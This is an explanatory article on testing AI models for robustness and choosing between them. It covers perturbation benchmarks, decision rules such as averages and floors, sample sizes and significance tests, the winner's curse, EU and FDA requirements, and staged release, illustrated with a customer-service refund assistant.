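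To test robustness to attacks, testers should adapt their attempts to the model's responses. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* applies automated adaptive attacks to 16 models, starting from exam questions that each model has answered correctly. Starting from correct answers saves effort, but it means a model can only lose points, and some of the losses may be due to chance. Repeating the original questions without an attack would show how many. For the billing assistant, the testers should work on a copy of the system with no real money and spend the same number of hours on each candidate, because the one tested least may otherwise appear the safest.

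### The same design for a robot

LIBERO-MOR groups its perturbations by where they enter a robot's control system. Ten affect the camera images, four affect the written instruction, three affect the robot's readings of its own position, three affect the commands to its motors, and two affect the robot's surroundings. An engineer can then trace a weakness to the part that needs work. Chen and colleagues ran each model 13,200 times with perturbations. The table shows success rates in percent.

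| Model | Clean | All perturbed | Images | Instruction | Position readings | Motor commands | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 64.9 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 73.8 |
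| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 31.2 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tied on clean runs but were almost eight points apart under perturbation. π0.5 was best in four of the five perturbation groups, but only fourth when the camera images were poor. The differences were even larger for individual perturbations. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of runs and TBD-VLA in 64.5 percent. When the robot lost all readings of its own position, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5 percent and TBD-VLA in 0.5 percent. The right model for a buyer therefore depends on whether their robot is more likely to have shaky cameras or failed position sensors.

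The size of the drops is less certain than these differences. At least six of the seven models lost 22 to 34 points under the mildest image compression, a JPEG quality of 90, which most people can't distinguish from the original. π0.5 succeeded in 93 percent of runs with five extra objects in the scene, nearly its clean score, but in only 75.5 percent with one. The models may be that sensitive, or the perturbed runs may have differed from the clean ones in some unintended way.

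A control could distinguish these explanations. The tester runs each item through the perturbation software with the severity set to zero, and the score should match the clean score. LIBERO-MOR has no such runs. Its comparisons between models are safer because all seven faced the same conditions.

### Can the list ever be complete?

Teams find more problems with a systematic list of tests than with an improvised one, even if the list misses some. No team can list everything that will go wrong, so a model may pass the test and still fail on its first day of deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues call their own list of abilities a starting point. In one of their user studies, a team that had already tested its commercial product extensively found new bugs with CheckList. In another, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

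The team can also estimate how much its list leaves out. It takes a fresh sample of conversations and counts those that fit none of the listed conditions. Let u be their share. In the worst case, the model that leads on the listed conditions gets all the others wrong and its rival gets them all right. The leader still has the higher expected accuracy if

its lead on the listed conditions > u ÷ (1 − u).

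If 12 of 300 conversations fit no condition, u is 4 percent, and a lead of more than 4.2 points is safe. With sampling error, u could be about 7 percent, which raises the required lead to roughly 7.4 points. An incomplete list of conditions can therefore support a choice between two models, though it may not be enough to decide whether either is good enough to deploy.

The list should also grow as users report failures. Xian and colleagues propose linking a specification to incident reports so that these reports lead to improvements. For example, if a customer receives a double refund because two tools returned different dates, the team can add that conflict to the list and rerun the test before the next update.

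None of this works against attackers, who will look for whatever the list omits. To stop them, the company needs limits that hold even when the assistant is fooled. For example, if the payment software blocks any refund larger than the original charge, no wording can get the assistant to pay more.

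## How to decide from the results

A robustness test gives every model a score in every condition. The company needs a rule for choosing a model from those scores, and it should write the rule down before seeing the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever rule favors the model it already prefers.

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant has tested models A and B on billing questions and refunds. In its logs, 70 percent of requests are clean, 20 percent leave out something the assistant needs, and in 10 percent the search tool returns an outdated policy document. The table gives invented scores, in percent.

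| Task | Model | Clean (70%) | Incomplete request (20%) | Outdated policy (10%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | A | 94 | 92 | 85 | 92.7 | 85 |
| Billing | B | 91 | 84 | 83 | 88.8 | 83 |
| Refunds | A | 90 | 62 | 55 | 80.9 | 55 |
| Refunds | B | 86 | 80 | 78 | 84.0 | 78 |

### Average, worst case and floor

The weighted average is the expected accuracy in use. For A on refunds, it is 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 62 + 0.1 × 55 = 80.9. By this measure, A is better for billing by 3.9 points, and B is better for refunds by 3.1 points. A has the higher clean accuracy on both tasks, so a company that looked only at clean scores would have used A for both.

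The worst-case rule compares each model's lowest score. It also picks A for billing (85 against 83) and B for refunds (78 against 55).

A *floor* is a minimum score that a model must reach in every condition. The company can work one out from its costs. Suppose staff can handle a refund for $5, and a mistaken refund costs $20 on average to put right. If the assistant's accuracy is a, automation saves money only when

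(1 − a) × 20 < 5, which means a > 75 percent.

With a floor of 75 on refunds, A fails in two conditions and B passes in all three.

The rules agree here, but each can lead to a bad decision. The average can hide a low score in one condition. For example, A could score as low as 47 percent on billing questions with outdated policies and still have a higher average than B. The average also counts all mistakes equally and depends on shares that an attacker can change at will.

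The worst-case rule doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. If one model scored 95, 95 and 70 in the three conditions and another scored 80, 80 and 71, the rule would favor the second for its one-point lead in the rarest condition, even though the first model's weighted average would be 92.5, against 79.1. A single very harsh condition can also decide the whole comparison. The rule makes most sense when the model faces attackers.

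A floor doesn't rank the models that pass it, and it can accept a model that scores 75.1 while rejecting one that scores 74.9. It can also reject every candidate, which may be the right result. If so, staff should keep doing the refunds, or at least those in the conditions where the models fail.

For ordinary variation and faults, the most sensible approach is to set minimum scores where failures are serious, then choose the model with the highest weighted average among those that pass. Attacks need separate minimum scores and should not be weighted. In the example, this approach selects A for billing and B for refunds. If a fifth of the requests are refunds, the pair would be right 91.0 percent of the time. Using B for both tasks would be simpler but would lower that to 87.8 percent. A alone would reach 90.3 percent, but it falls below the minimum score for refunds.

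### Choosing the steadiest model first

In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) propose a different order of priorities. They tested 13 language models on three multiple-choice benchmarks with 10 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a user's question. The prompts varied in style, with instructions such as to be cautious, be brief or give only the letter of the answer.

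Each model gets a mean score and a fluctuation, which is the standard deviation of its overall score across the prompts. The steadiest quarter of the models gets the grade AAA, and the least steady quarter gets BBB. For agents and high-stakes uses, Song and colleagues recommend choosing a stable grade first and then the best scorer within it, though they say the rule isn't meant to be universal. They reason that an agent calls the model many times, and one badly formatted answer or wrong tool choice can ruin the whole task. This is plausible, but their multiple-choice tests can't measure how often such an error ruins a task.

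Of the 13 models, the rule picks Seed-1.6, which has an AAA grade and the highest mean score (81.87), so choosing for stability doesn't lower the mean score here. The rule works less well for a buyer who can only choose between two of the other models.

| Model | Grade | Fluctuation | Mean score | Lowest to highest overall score | Lowest on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AAA | 1.30 | 59.13 | 57.00 to 61.00 | 57 |
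| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | BBB | 2.63 | 67.27 | 63.33 to 70.33 | 45 |

The rule picks Qwen3-32B, although its best overall score is below Gemini's worst. The MMLU-Pro results alone give some reason for caution about Gemini. It scored between 71 and 77 percent under eight of the prompts, but 51 and 45 percent under the other two, where Qwen3-32B did better. A developer who controls the prompt can avoid those two, but one who expects frequent prompt changes has a reason to prefer Qwen3-32B for questions like those in MMLU-Pro.

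The billing scores show the same problem. B's standard deviation across the three conditions is 4.4 points and A's is 4.7, so a strict stability-first rule favors B even though A is more accurate in every condition. An unstable model is risky because of its low scores, which can be checked directly with a floor.

The grades are also imprecise. If the 10 prompts are a random sample of reasonable ones, a fluctuation of 1.30 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.4, which covers grades from AAA to BBB. Because the grades are relative to other models, a quarter of any large group will get BBB, even if all of them are steady enough for the job.

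### How many cases a floor needs

If B's 78 percent on refunds with outdated policies comes from 400 cases, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 400), or 2.1 points. The 95 percent interval then runs from 73.9 to 82.1, so B's true accuracy could be below the floor. With 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 75.4 to 80.6, just above the floor.

A company that wants to avoid approving an unfit model should require the whole interval to be above the floor. But this rule can easily reject a good model. If B's true accuracy is 78 percent, it has only about a 62 percent chance of passing with 1,000 cases, because an unlucky sample can lower its score. About 1,500 cases would raise that chance to 80 percent.

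Testing for failures that should never happen requires even more cases. If an assistant makes no forbidden refunds in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate of forbidden refunds is about 3 ÷ n. An assistant with a perfect record in 1,000 cases could therefore still have a rate of 0.3 percent, or 300 forbidden refunds in 100,000 cases.

### Comparing two models

On clean refunds, A scores 90 percent and B 86. With 400 cases, that is 360 correct against 344. If the two models had answered different cases, this gap could easily be due to chance. But when both answer the same cases, the company can ignore every case where both are right or both are wrong and look only at the rest. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses

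z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c).

A z value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. If b is 28 and c is 12, z is 2.5 and A's lead is significant. If b is 48 and c is 32, the scores are the same as in the first example, but z is 1.8 and the lead is not significant. The company therefore needs to keep the result of every case, because the two percentages alone don't show whether the lead is significant.

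B leads by 3.1 points in average refund accuracy, but it may not be better. With 400 cases per condition, the 95 percent interval for its lead runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points, calculated as if the models had answered different cases. About 84 percent of the uncertainty comes from the clean condition, which has the largest weight in the average. Splitting the same 1,200 cases into 750 clean, 300 incomplete and 150 with outdated policies would narrow the interval to between 0.2 and 6.0 points. But 150 outdated-policy cases are far too few to check whether a model meets the accuracy floor, so evaluators have to choose the decision rule before they plan the test.

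These calculations assume independent cases. If 1,000 cases are really five rewordings of each of 200 refund requests, a model that fails one version will often fail the others. Let k be the number of versions per request and r the correlation between results on the same request. Then

effective number of cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With five versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 cases give only about as much information as 333 independent ones. B's interval widens to between 73.5 and 82.5, so it is no longer entirely above the floor. Writing new requests would narrow the interval much more than writing more versions of the same ones.

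The more comparisons you make, the more likely you are to find a significant difference by chance. Comparing A and B in three conditions on two tasks takes six tests. If the models were equal everywhere and the tests were independent, you would still have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5 percent level. The simplest correction is to divide the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.8 percent here. The 28-to-12 result has a probability of about 1 percent under pure chance, which is above the corrected level, so it would no longer count as significant.

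Floors don't need this correction when a model has to pass all of them. A model that is below the floor in one condition can pass only through a lucky result in that condition, however many others it passes. With 95 percent intervals, the chance of that is at most about 2.5 percent. Adding floors makes it harder for good models to pass. A model with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of six independent floors has only a 53 percent chance of clearing them all. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a model below the floor will pass. If ten models are all slightly below a floor, the chance that at least one passes can reach 22 percent.

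### Why the winner's score is too high

When a company picks the highest-scoring model from a large group, that model's score tends to be partly due to luck. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and each answers 400 cases. If their errors are independent, the top score will be about 83 percent on average, so the winner will do about three points worse in use than in the test. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

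Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on public leaderboards. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries when they took their data, with two tied for first at 79.2 percent. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that draw. Every model keeps its results on the same tasks, so the comparison stays paired.
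2. Record how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and multiply by √(268 ÷ 500), because smaller samples are noisier.

The result, 0.9 points, lowers the leaders' estimated accuracy to 78.3 percent. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30 percent of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26 percent. The test couldn't determine the order of the thirteen models in the leading group.

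Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The researchers tested the correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring that winner on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks also reduces the inflation in the winner's score, but only by the square root of the increase, so cutting it from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take 4,500 tasks instead of 500.

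Despite the winner's curse, the top scorer is usually still the best choice if all the models answered the same cases. But the company should test it again on fresh cases. It should use the new score, not the winning one, to check whether the model meets the required minimum and to forecast the number of mistakes.

### What official rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but gives no number. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

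The provider therefore has to choose the thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires tests before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. One example would be a floor of 75 percent, with a confidence level and sample size fixed in advance. A provider that sets the floor just below scores it has already seen would not meet this requirement.

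These duties do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, which are meant to give providers a concrete way to show compliance. An ordinary billing assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

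In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports. The guidance is not binding, but its requests are more specific than the EU's. The FDA draft recommends:

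- confidence intervals for all performance estimates
- separate results for important patient groups, clinical sites and types of equipment
- performance criteria that the manufacturer sets before the validation study
- test data from sites that did not supply the training data, with three or more geographically diverse US sites as an example
- an explanation of what happens when the device loses some of its inputs

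Several items on the draft's list would have helped hospitals judge Epic's sepsis model, but the manufacturer supplies the performance criteria, which are not on the list. The FDA is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI. In August, it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate them before and after release (FDA, 2026).

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework calls for organizations to test their systems and document the results, but they decide how much risk to accept. Its 2026 report on statistical models can help them decide how much uncertainty to attach to a score. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods for measuring robustness, but testers still have to decide how much robustness is enough.

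A company that follows all of these documents must therefore still choose its own floor. The cost calculation that produced the 75 percent figure is one way to justify that choice to an auditor.

### Releasing in stages

Even a good test relies on a guess about future conditions, so the company should release the assistant gradually. At first, the assistant can suggest refund decisions while staff make them. This lets the company measure how the model does on the real mix of requests without harming customers. However, only about 100 of the first 1,000 refunds will involve an outdated policy, so the estimate for that condition will have a margin of error of about 8 points.

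Next, the assistant can handle a small share of refunds alone, with a limit on each payment. The company should decide beforehand which results would move the assistant back a stage, such as one payment to the wrong customer or accuracy below the floor. It should also keep the old process running until the new one has passed, so that it can still go back.

After full release, staff might check 200 randomly chosen refunds a week. If B's accuracy is 84 percent, the weekly figure has a standard error of 2.6 points, so an alarm set at 79 percent would rarely go off by chance, but it would miss gradual changes. If the share of outdated policies rose from 10 to 30 percent and clean requests fell to 50 percent, B's expected accuracy would drop only to 82.4 percent. The company would notice this much sooner if a program counted how often the search tool returns an expired document, which it can do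 for every request.

Such a change would mean more mistakes, but it wouldn't change which model to use. A beats B on billing in all three conditions, so no mix of them favors B. On refunds, A fails the floor whatever the mix. For choices like these, a change in the scores themselves is a better reason to retest than a change in the shares. The company should rerun the relevant parts of the test when:

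- the vendor updates the model
- the company changes its prompt, its tools or the software around the model
- a new refund policy or price plan takes effect
- requests that fit none of the tested conditions become common
- an unacceptable failure or a new kind of attack occurs
- the weekly check sets off an alarm

Changes to the surrounding software are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) cites results from a coding benchmark where changing the *harness*, the software that runs the agent, moved one model's score by 5.1 points and another's by 2.8. A 5.1-point drop could easily take B below the refund floor.

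Manufacturers of medical devices can agree on some retests in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that, according to Knobbe Martens, describe which modifications a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. Similarly, the billing company and its vendor could agree that no model update goes live until it has met the refund floors again.

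### How much testing is worth paying for

Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. The full plan for the billing assistant has six tasks, each tested on clean inputs and under ordinary variation, faults and attacks at three severities. That makes six clean cells and 54 perturbed ones. With 1,000 cases per cell and two models, the company would need 120,000 runs, and people would have to check many of the cases.

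Most cells don't need 1,000 cases. Suppose the company starts with 100 refund cases per model in each of the three conditions, and the scores match those in the table. A's scores of 62 and 55 are already clearly below the floor, and both models are clearly above it on clean requests. Only B's scores of 80 and 78 remain uncertain. Adding 900 cases to each of those two cells would bring the total to 2,400 runs instead of 6,000. Because the company looks at the results twice, it should use 97.5 percent intervals instead of 95 percent ones. The interval for B's 78 would still be above the floor, but barely.

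For frequent retests, a small fixed set of tasks can be enough to catch large changes. Conn built one from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks, by looking for tasks where a single run reliably tracks the full benchmark score. Only 22 tasks met a moderate standard. In a case study, 13 evaluations with a small set cost $27.86 in total. Revised instructions cut the agent's running cost by 58 percent, a difference too large to blame on chance. The agent's score also rose from 36.5 to 42.4 percent, but that change could easily have been luck. Conn recommends the method for comparing two versions of the same system, not for ranking models. A billing company could use such a set after every prompt change and save the full test for new models and new policies.

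How much to spend on a more precise test depends on the stakes. If the company handles 100,000 refunds a year, B's 3.1-point lead prevents about 3,100 mistakes. At $20 each, that saves about $62,000, so a test that costs a few thousand dollars is worthwhile. A shop with 500 refunds a year would save only about $310 and should instead do a short check for unacceptable failures.

Clean accuracy can be enough to choose between models when mistakes do little harm, people check the results, and nobody gains by making the model fail. It also helps if perturbations are rare because the inputs come from a menu or a well-maintained database. If at most 5 percent of inputs are perturbed and one model leads by 4 points on clean inputs, the other model would have to lead by more than 76 points on perturbed inputs to be more accurate overall. A model that sorts film reviews could meet all these conditions.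 The refund assistant meets none of them, since it moves money, takes free text from strangers, and relies on documents that go out of date.
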